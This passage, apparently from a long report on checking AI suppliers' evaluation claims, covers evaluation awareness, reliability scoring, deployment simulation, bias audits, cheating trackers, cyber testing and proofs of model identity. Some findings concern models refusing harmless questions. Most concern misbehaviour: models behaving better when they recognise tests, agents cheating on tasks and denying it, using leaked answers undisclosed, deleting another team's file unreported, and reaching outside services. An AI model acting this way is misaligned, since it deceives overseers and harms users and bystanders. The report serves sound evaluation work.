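| Missed images as a share of all images | 0.9% | 0.8% |

Thinking mode looks worse in the third row and about equal in the last because it produced fewer forbidden images in the first place. OpenAI warns that none of these figures represents ordinary traffic. A deployer can use them to compare the two modes under attack, but not to estimate how many forbidden images its customers will receive.

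### When a model recognises a test

Developers measure evaluation awareness in several ways. They can show a conversation to a separate copy of the model and ask whether it comes from a test. They can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, or for metagaming, which means reasoning about how someone will judge or oversee its work. They can also examine the model's activations, as Anthropic does.

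In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues applied the first two approaches to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The table includes tests for scheming (a model covertly pursuing its own aims) and reward hacking (a model cheating the scoring of a task). AIME is a mathematics competition.

| Where the conversations came from | Judged to be a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
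|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Real use of ChatGPT | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| AIME | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

The first column measures whether the model can recognise a test, which is easy when the question looks like an exam. It does not measure whether the model thought about being tested while answering, which it rarely did on AIME. A model that recognises a mathematics test still has to solve the problems, unless it has some reason to fail on purpose. On alignment tests, however, a model may behave well because it recognises the test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such awareness has already influenced alignment test results.

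Anthropic's cards in 2026 relied partly on activations, because a model may suspect it is being tested without writing that. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an AI investigator with access to these internal signals reviewed each audit conversation, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the signals connected the suspicion to something the model chose to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit conversations scored that high, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

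cheema's complaint is that the card gives almost no estimate of how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. I.e. a reader learns that 43% of the evidence is doubtful but not how to correct for it.

Suppose an audit of 1,000 conversations finds ten cases of serious misbehaviour, and the model's suspicion that it was being tested shaped its choices in 430 of the conversations. If all ten cases were among the other 570, the rate there was about 1.8%, compared with 1.0% overall. That correction would be tolerable if the 570 resembled real use, but they may be milder, because the model may find the scenarios with the strongest temptations easiest to recognise as tests.

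Anthropic has measured the effect of test awareness more directly by suppressing the internal signals associated with being tested and running the audit again. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model then cooperated more often with misuse and with harmful instructions from deployers. Deception and attempts to gain power changed little, and the model still misbehaved less than two older Claude models did without suppression. For Claude Opus 4.7, released the same month, suppression increased deception more than it had in earlier models. These results suggest that the audits make models look somewhat better than they are but still have some value. Suppression can also disturb other things in the network, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

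Outsiders can try the simpler method of telling the model that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With the same line, Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

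Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated on most of peralice's other traps, but it did exploit flaws in the scoring system of an ordinary programming task. peralice calls the work tentative, and had picked the wording that looked most revealing in earlier tests. Still, a deployer should be wary of a low cheating rate from tests that look like traps, particularly if the model can recognise traps. Evidence of misbehaviour is less affected, since a model that cheats when it identifies a possible test is unlikely to be more honest when it doesn't.

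### Right once or right every time

A company that uses a model to read ten thousand invoices needs it to work every time, but benchmarks rarely measure this kind of reliability. Kelly and colleagues at Google built one to measure it. It contains 136 families of four similar questions, such as how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. Each model answered every question six times.

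The ordinary score is the share of answers that are right. The strict score is the probability that four answers drawn at random from the six are right for all four questions in a family, or 16 right answers in a row. For one question with *c* right answers out of six, the probability is:

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(*c*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four of the *c* right answers. Six right answers give 1, five give 1/3 and four give 1/15. The family's score is the product of the four probabilities. A model with one wrong answer out of 24 is therefore right 96% of the time, but its strict score for that family is only 33%.

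| Model | Single tries | All 16 right |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single tries and averaged 86% on the strict measure, which requires all 16 tries at a question to be correct. If Astra's errors had been random, it would have got all 16 right on only about 70% of questions. It did better because most of its errors were on a few questions that it got wrong every time.

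Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes. A deployer can reduce the occasional errors by asking a question several times and taking the most common answer. This does not help with questions the model always gets wrong, but rewording them may. Among the 12 best models, most question families with any error had it in only one of their four questions.

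The 86% may not match the reliability a deployer sees in everyday work. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed, so the set is harder for models than ordinary simple questions. The models also had no tools, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. For a company that works only with text, the text results are more relevant. In those results, the nine best models scored 83% to 97% on the strict measure.

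People got 90.8% of the original questions right, but each person answered a question once and never saw the variants, so this figure is comparable to the models' single tries, not to the 86%. Even that comparison somewhat favors people, because the researchers removed questions that fewer than three of four people could solve. Someone who was right 90.8% of the time, with random errors, would get 16 in a row only about 21% of the time.

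Comparisons between models are safer because all of them were given the same questions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers, and OpenAI's models took the top two places, which is some evidence against favouritism. An audit by an Anthropic model found that only 3% of the answers marked wrong were possibly right. Safeguards also explain some of the difference between models. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6% of the time, although the questions it refused were harmless, and these refusals alone lowered its score on the strict measure by 4.4 points.

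### Research tasks inside OpenAI

Benchmark questions take a minute or two, while much paid work takes hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents finish tasks from the company's own researchers without help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

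These are real tasks, which makes the estimates more relevant to users than most benchmark scores. But researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. The rise understates progress if they assign harder work as the agents improve, and overstates it if they have learned which tasks suit an agent. Each task's length is also an estimate of how long a person would have needed.

The 46% average spans results from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs models for customers. It is a poor basis for planning at a software company whose work resembles the latter. Such a company may also lack OpenAI's budget. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of agents' work a day.

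The 46% is the share of whole tasks finished without help, while the 86% in *Humanity's First Exam* is the share of short questions answered correctly 16 times in a row, so the difference between them also doesn't measure how much harder real work is. A deployer would get a better comparison by testing the same agent on its own staff's tasks, sorted by type and length, at a price the deployer is willing to pay.

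### Replaying real conversations

To predict how often a new model will misbehave in use, a supplier can test it on what users have actually asked. OpenAI described such a method in December 2025 under the name production evaluations, and developed it into what it now calls deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues set out the steps:

1. Draw a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations and remove identifying details.
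2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Have another model check the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour and look for new ones.
5. Use the share of bad replies as the forecast, then repeat the same checks on real traffic after release.

The analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. GPT-5.2 judged 5.1% of the replayed conversations to be tests, close to the 5.4% for real ones, so evaluation awareness should distort the results much less than in evaluations that models recognise more often.

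OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports forecasts of the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, such as lying about the use of tools. Across this and earlier releases, the forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

Most rates change little from one model to the next, so a forecaster could do well by predicting no change. Williams and colleagues compared forecasts for GPT-5.4 with this baseline.

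| Change in the real rate | Kinds of misbehaviour | Simulation closer than "no change" |
|---|---:|---:|
| By a factor of 1.5 or more | 11 | 8 |
| Smaller | 9 | 3 |
| All | 20 | 11 |

Overall, the simulation did not beat the naive guess on the measure chosen in advance. It was more useful for large changes, which matter most to a release decision. It also beat OpenAI's usual test, which reuses prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where the two could be compared on large changes, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 and the usual test in 7.

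The least accurate forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error appears to have come from differences between the test environment and the real one. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was generating the test replies with different software from ChatGPT's, which they have since fixed. They estimate that the largest remaining error would have been about a factor of 2.5 if the environments had matched perfectly.

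The team fixed the forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, but after the model's release and using a method improved since then, so they were not quite forecasts in the usual sense. The same grading model checked both the simulated and the real replies. If it misses some kind of lie, it will miss it in both, and the two rates will agree while both are too low.

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model acts as an agent, because it may edit files or send requests. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses, and gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, records of past responses and read-only access to some services. A model asked to tell the real run from the simulated one chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when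 the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

In that setting, GPT-5.4's misbehaviour rates in simulation roughly matched its real ones. Predicting a new model's behaviour is harder, because the new model may use the tools in ways the old one never did.

OpenAI says the method can't measure anything that happens less often than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, for example, has only about a one in ten chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Suppliers therefore still need tests that deliberately provoke rare but disastrous failures.

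For a business customer, the bigger limitation may be that OpenAI's main study replayed no conversations from ChatGPT Enterprise, none with attached files, and none from companies that build on the models through OpenAI's programming interface. A bank's chatbot has its own instructions and users, so its misbehaviour rates could be quite different. Those rates may also change over time, since misbehaviour rates often varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next. A deployer with enough records, and permission to use them, could replay its own conversations before switching models.

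Williams and colleagues also replayed public conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and the replays correctly identified which of two models would behave better about 64% of the time. OpenAI notes that people who volunteer their chats may avoid sensitive subjects, and that AI use has changed since then. Even so, outsiders could use such replays to roughly gauge which problems are common, without the supplier's permission to see its logs.

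## How outsiders can check a supplier's claims

Anyone with access to a supplier's document can check whether it describes a test in enough detail for readers to judge the test. People who can also use the model can run their own tests. A few government institutes and research groups get more access, such as a version of the model without its safeguards or several days inside the supplier's offices, but they usually need the supplier's agreement.

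### Judging a test by its description

Suppliers often cite a few test scores as evidence that a model gives no dangerous help with biological weapons. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting such tests, after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. The first version covers benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons and has 28 criteria in six groups.

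| Group | Examples of what a report should state |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | Which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out; a sample question |
| Construction and grading | Number of questions; who or what graded the answers |
| Elicitation (getting the model's best performance) | Exact version; active safeguards; prompts and tools |
| Model performance | Uncertainty; number of runs |
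| Comparison | How human experts did and how the testers recruited them |
| Interpretation | What evidence would have changed the conclusion; time allowed for interpreting results before release; notable disagreements |

Details of how a test was run can change what a score means. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its models o1 and o3 both scored 59% on a virology test, which looked like no progress. OpenAI had used a format with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which developed the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model must pick out every correct answer. In that format, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

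In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to the reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025, before the standard existed. They counted 23 criteria. At least one report fully or partly met each of 16 criteria, and none met the other seven. The results for individual tests were much lower. Google's report met at most 5 of the 19 applicable criteria for any one test, and Anthropic's met at most 11 of 23. OpenAI's met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another.

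Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, the model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and about the same on the other three. Google's report showed that the model had improved, but not that it had reached expert level on these questions.

None of the three reports gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation or a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion. More than a year later, Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 also lacked such a statement. Without a sample question, readers can't tell whether Anthropic's private set of 33 questions on bioweapons tested recall of facts or the ability to plan.

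Some of these details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the supplier show them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and print that body's statement in the report. Readers then have to trust that body, but they no longer rely on the supplier alone.

All three assessors had helped to write the standard, and they acknowledge that others might score the reports differently. They did invite the companies to object before finalising the results. The standard covers only reporting, so a supplier could get full marks for describing a useless test well.

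### What suppliers test and what outsiders test

A supplier can describe its tests well and still leave out whole subjects. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that suppliers published when they released models with 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. The comparison covered seven subjects, including bias, privacy, unequal performance between groups, energy use and the working conditions of people who label data. Each subject scored 0 if a report didn't mention it and 3 if the report gave enough detail to understand the result. Suppliers' reports averaged 0.77, and outsiders' averaged 2.64.

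Reuel and colleagues' method probably widened this gap. They found outside studies by searching for tests of each subject, so those studies nearly always contained relevant results, while a supplier's report could score 0 for anything it left out. They also did not assess the quality of the tests.

Outsiders can measure bias by sending a model questions, but they can't find out how much energy its training used or what the supplier paid its data workers. Only 8% of suppliers' reports covered those workers, and outsiders had published almost nothing on them either. Suppliers' reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. One developer told researchers that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us."

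Outsiders mostly study popular models from the United States and China. A deployer that chooses a little-known model may therefore find neither a detailed report from its supplier nor an independent test.

Even for capability benchmarks, readers can seldom compare two parties' results. *Evaluation Cards* draws on about 102,000 published results and finds that for 98.2% of combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. In 94 of the 181 cases where more than one organisation had measured the same thing, the scores differed by more than 5%. Different settings could explain many of these gaps, and chance some, but suppliers rarely give the settings. For 180 combinations that both a supplier and an outsider had reported, the suppliers gave none of the basic details needed to rerun the test, and the outsiders gave about 17% of them.

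### Gender Shades and its follow-up

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) audited face-analysis systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the maker of Face++, using only the access that any developer could get. It found error rates of up to 34.7% for women with darker skin and at most 0.8% for men with lighter skin. Buolamwini and Gebru sent the paper to the companies in December 2017 and named them when they published it in February 2018. All three released new versions within seven months.

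Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The gap in the table is the difference between the highest and lowest error rates among the groups.

| System | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Face++ | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
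| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |

Error rates fell most for women with darker skin, by 18 to 30 percentage points. The follow-up also covered Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not tested. For women with darker skin, Amazon's error rate was 31.4% and Kairos's was 22.5%, while neither made any errors on men with lighter skin.

This is good but not conclusive evidence that public naming works. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved too, and the three named companies may already have been working on the problem. Raji and Buolamwini suggest that naming several competitors at once put pressure on each to catch up.

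The follow-up also explains why IBM's own error rate was much lower than the auditors'. IBM had reported an error rate of 3.46% for women with darker skin on its own version of the test, but the auditors measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers for which its system was at least 99% confident. A customer that used every answer could have expected an error rate closer to the auditors' figure.

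A narrow audit can also lead suppliers to improve only what it tested. NIST later tested 189 algorithms for matching faces, a different task from the one audited, and found that false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African-American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

### A public tracker of cheating agents

Gender Shades tested each system twice, whereas a tracker keeps adding new models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which went online in December 2026, has 17 benchmarks. One measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, using 25 scenarios in 11 environments and giving the agent five tries at each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and did not report it.

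The table shows 8 of the 20 models. The figures for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
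| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Each figure is an average over the 25 scenarios. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, the same as a model that cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. A deployer should therefore look for results on scenarios that resemble its own work.

The suppliers' system cards report more varied results. In one coding test, about 70% of the time, Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without telling the user. GPT-6 Astra's rates in tests of whether it respects restrictions ranged from 0% to 19%. These figures don't contradict the tracker, since they concern earlier versions and other situations. But a buyer who saw only Fable 5.2's 4.1% might not think to check whether the model hides where its answers come from. The tracker's main advantage is that it gives rival models the same test.

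Some models may also have behaved well because they recognised the scenarios as tests. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data, but this also prevents readers from checking how realistic the items are. The company is also not a complete outsider, since Anthropic and OpenAI both report results from its prompt injection benchmark in their system cards. Readers should consult the tracker's published independence policy before relying on the ranking.

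### Cheating and capability scores

An agent that finds a test's answers online can score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three prompts and checked all 1,518 logs. When the prompt did not forbid cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% legitimately. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answer from the test's own files. A strict warning made cheating much less common but did not stop it.

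Kouremetis points out that Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported a score of nearly 100% on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, without an audit for cheating. This doesn't show that Opus 4.6 cheated, and NIST had earlier found cheating in only 0.3% of the Cybench logs it examined. But readers would need the logs to rule out cheating, and only the supplier has the logs from its own tests.

Outsiders testing a model can't rely on it to admit cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested on hacking tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. Cheating rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). In one case, a configuration error had made the task impossible,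 but the model kept trying, wrote code to reach an internet service outside AISI and set off a security alert. AISI's staff review runs by hand so that cheating doesn't distort the capability results they publish.

### Reviewing the evidence on Claude Mythos Preview

People without access to a model can still review other people's results. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was a leap in hacking ability and gave it only to selected organisations. Sceptics suspected exaggeration. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collects the public evidence and distinguishes finding software flaws from writing exploits for them.

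The evidence on exploits supported Anthropic's claims. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index and estimated that the model was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger than an early version that some testers had used. Some sceptics had argued that the model was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was roughly true of the early version. Several benchmarks were also too easy to show differences between the best models.

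The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In April, the number of serious flaws on public record at 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262% above. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a widely used program that people and other AI tools had already checked thoroughly, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier tools.

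The review shows that one ability improved more than the other, whereas Anthropic's announcement could easily leave readers thinking that both had improved equally. However, many of the scores in the index come from suppliers' own system cards and announcements, so the index would repeat any errors in them.

### Testers with special access

AISI can test models in ways that ordinary customers can't. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it ran the models without their safeguards against hacking on a simulated company network that had no deliberately planted weaknesses, and both found a way in. This is useful evidence of what someone could do with the models after stealing them or getting around the safeguards, but AISI warns that it does not reflect how the models perform for the public.

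AISI designed this test and published the result itself, so OpenAI did not control what readers learned. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also independently supported Anthropic's claim, finding a significant improvement on multi-step attacks. In one simulated network, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it.

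Private evaluators have to negotiate such terms. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two staff members of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) opens with a statement that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. Readers can't see the redacted material, but they know whether the investigators considered it important.

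When an outside evaluator's findings appear only in the supplier's card, the supplier decides how much to include. Sometimes the evaluator also wants secrecy, and Anthropic said it needed a third party's permission to describe two observations in its September card. STREAM asks suppliers to report notable disagreements about what the results mean, but readers may have to look elsewhere for them. For example, METR separately published its estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research after the September card came out.

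Evaluators also need to document their own work. ISED, a Canadian government department, asks them in *What information should AI evaluators share?* to state the purpose of a test, the uses it is meant to inform, and their data, metrics and procedures. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) gives step-by-step guidance on automated tests, including experiments on elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do. An outsider who does this poorly may conclude that a model lacks an ability it has.

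### Proving which model produced a result

A published score may also come from a different model than the one the customer is paying for. Meta's ranking for Llama 4 Maverick, for example, came from a version that users could not get. Cryptography offers a way to check whether the two models match without making the supplier reveal its parameters.

The supplier first publishes a hash of the model's parameter file, a short code computed from the whole file. Changing a single parameter changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. The supplier then has to prove that the model with this hash gave the answers in the test.

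In hardware attestation, a protected part of the processor computes hashes of the program and parameters it has loaded. It then signs these, together with the questions and answers, using a secret key that only the chip should hold. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's public records. Attestation usually slows the model only a little, so it is practical for large tests. But readers have to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted the key, which is a weak assumption when the supplier owns the computer. In 2025, an attack called TEE.fail extracted such keys from server processors using less than $1,000 of equipment and physical access to the machine.

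A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model gave an answer, without requiring trust in a chip. The supplier's software turns the model's calculation into a very large set of equations, then produces a short proof that parameters with the published hash satisfy all of them for a given question and answer. A reader can check the proof quickly and learns nothing else about the parameters. A false proof would have a negligible chance of passing the check.

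The drawback is that the proof takes a long time to produce. In 2024 a system called zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, a test with 1,000 passes would take more than ten days on the same equipment, and a long written answer may need many passes. Later systems may be faster, but the best models are much larger. These methods generally work with whole numbers, so the supplier has to round the parameters, and the model in the proof may differ slightly from the one customers use.

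Both methods prove that a certain model gave certain answers, but not that the test was the right one. Even if a proof had confirmed Epic's figures for its first sepsis model, hospitals would still have bought a model that missed most of the cases in Michigan. A supplier could also prove only its best result, or train the model on the test questions beforehand.

An outside evaluator can prevent some of this by choosing new questions after the supplier has published the model's hash. The supplier then can't have trained that model on those questions, and the evaluator decides what to test. Customers would still need their answers to come with a proof that the same model produced them, because otherwise the supplier could test one model and sell another.

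### Independence, cost and speed

Independent testing after release is often slow. Gender Shades tested its three systems in May 2017 and was published nine months later. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and Mythos 5.2 in November, so an audit that took nine months could describe a model several versions out of date. Automated tests such as Gray Swan's are much faster, but they measure only what their designers thought to test.

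Testing before release can prevent harm, but the supplier sets the deadline, and Reed and colleagues note that testers sometimes work under significant time pressure. A statement that an outside group tested the model is of little use to a deployer unless it includes how many days the group had, which version it tested and whether the safeguards were on.

Outside testing also costs money. Gray Swan has spent over $1 million on prizes for people who try to break models' safeguards. In its November competition, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8% succeeded. Few deployers could organise anything similar. A supplier can afford to, but an evaluator paid by the supplier has a reason to be lenient. A publicly funded institute avoids that problem, but it may still need the supplier's permission to test the next model before release.
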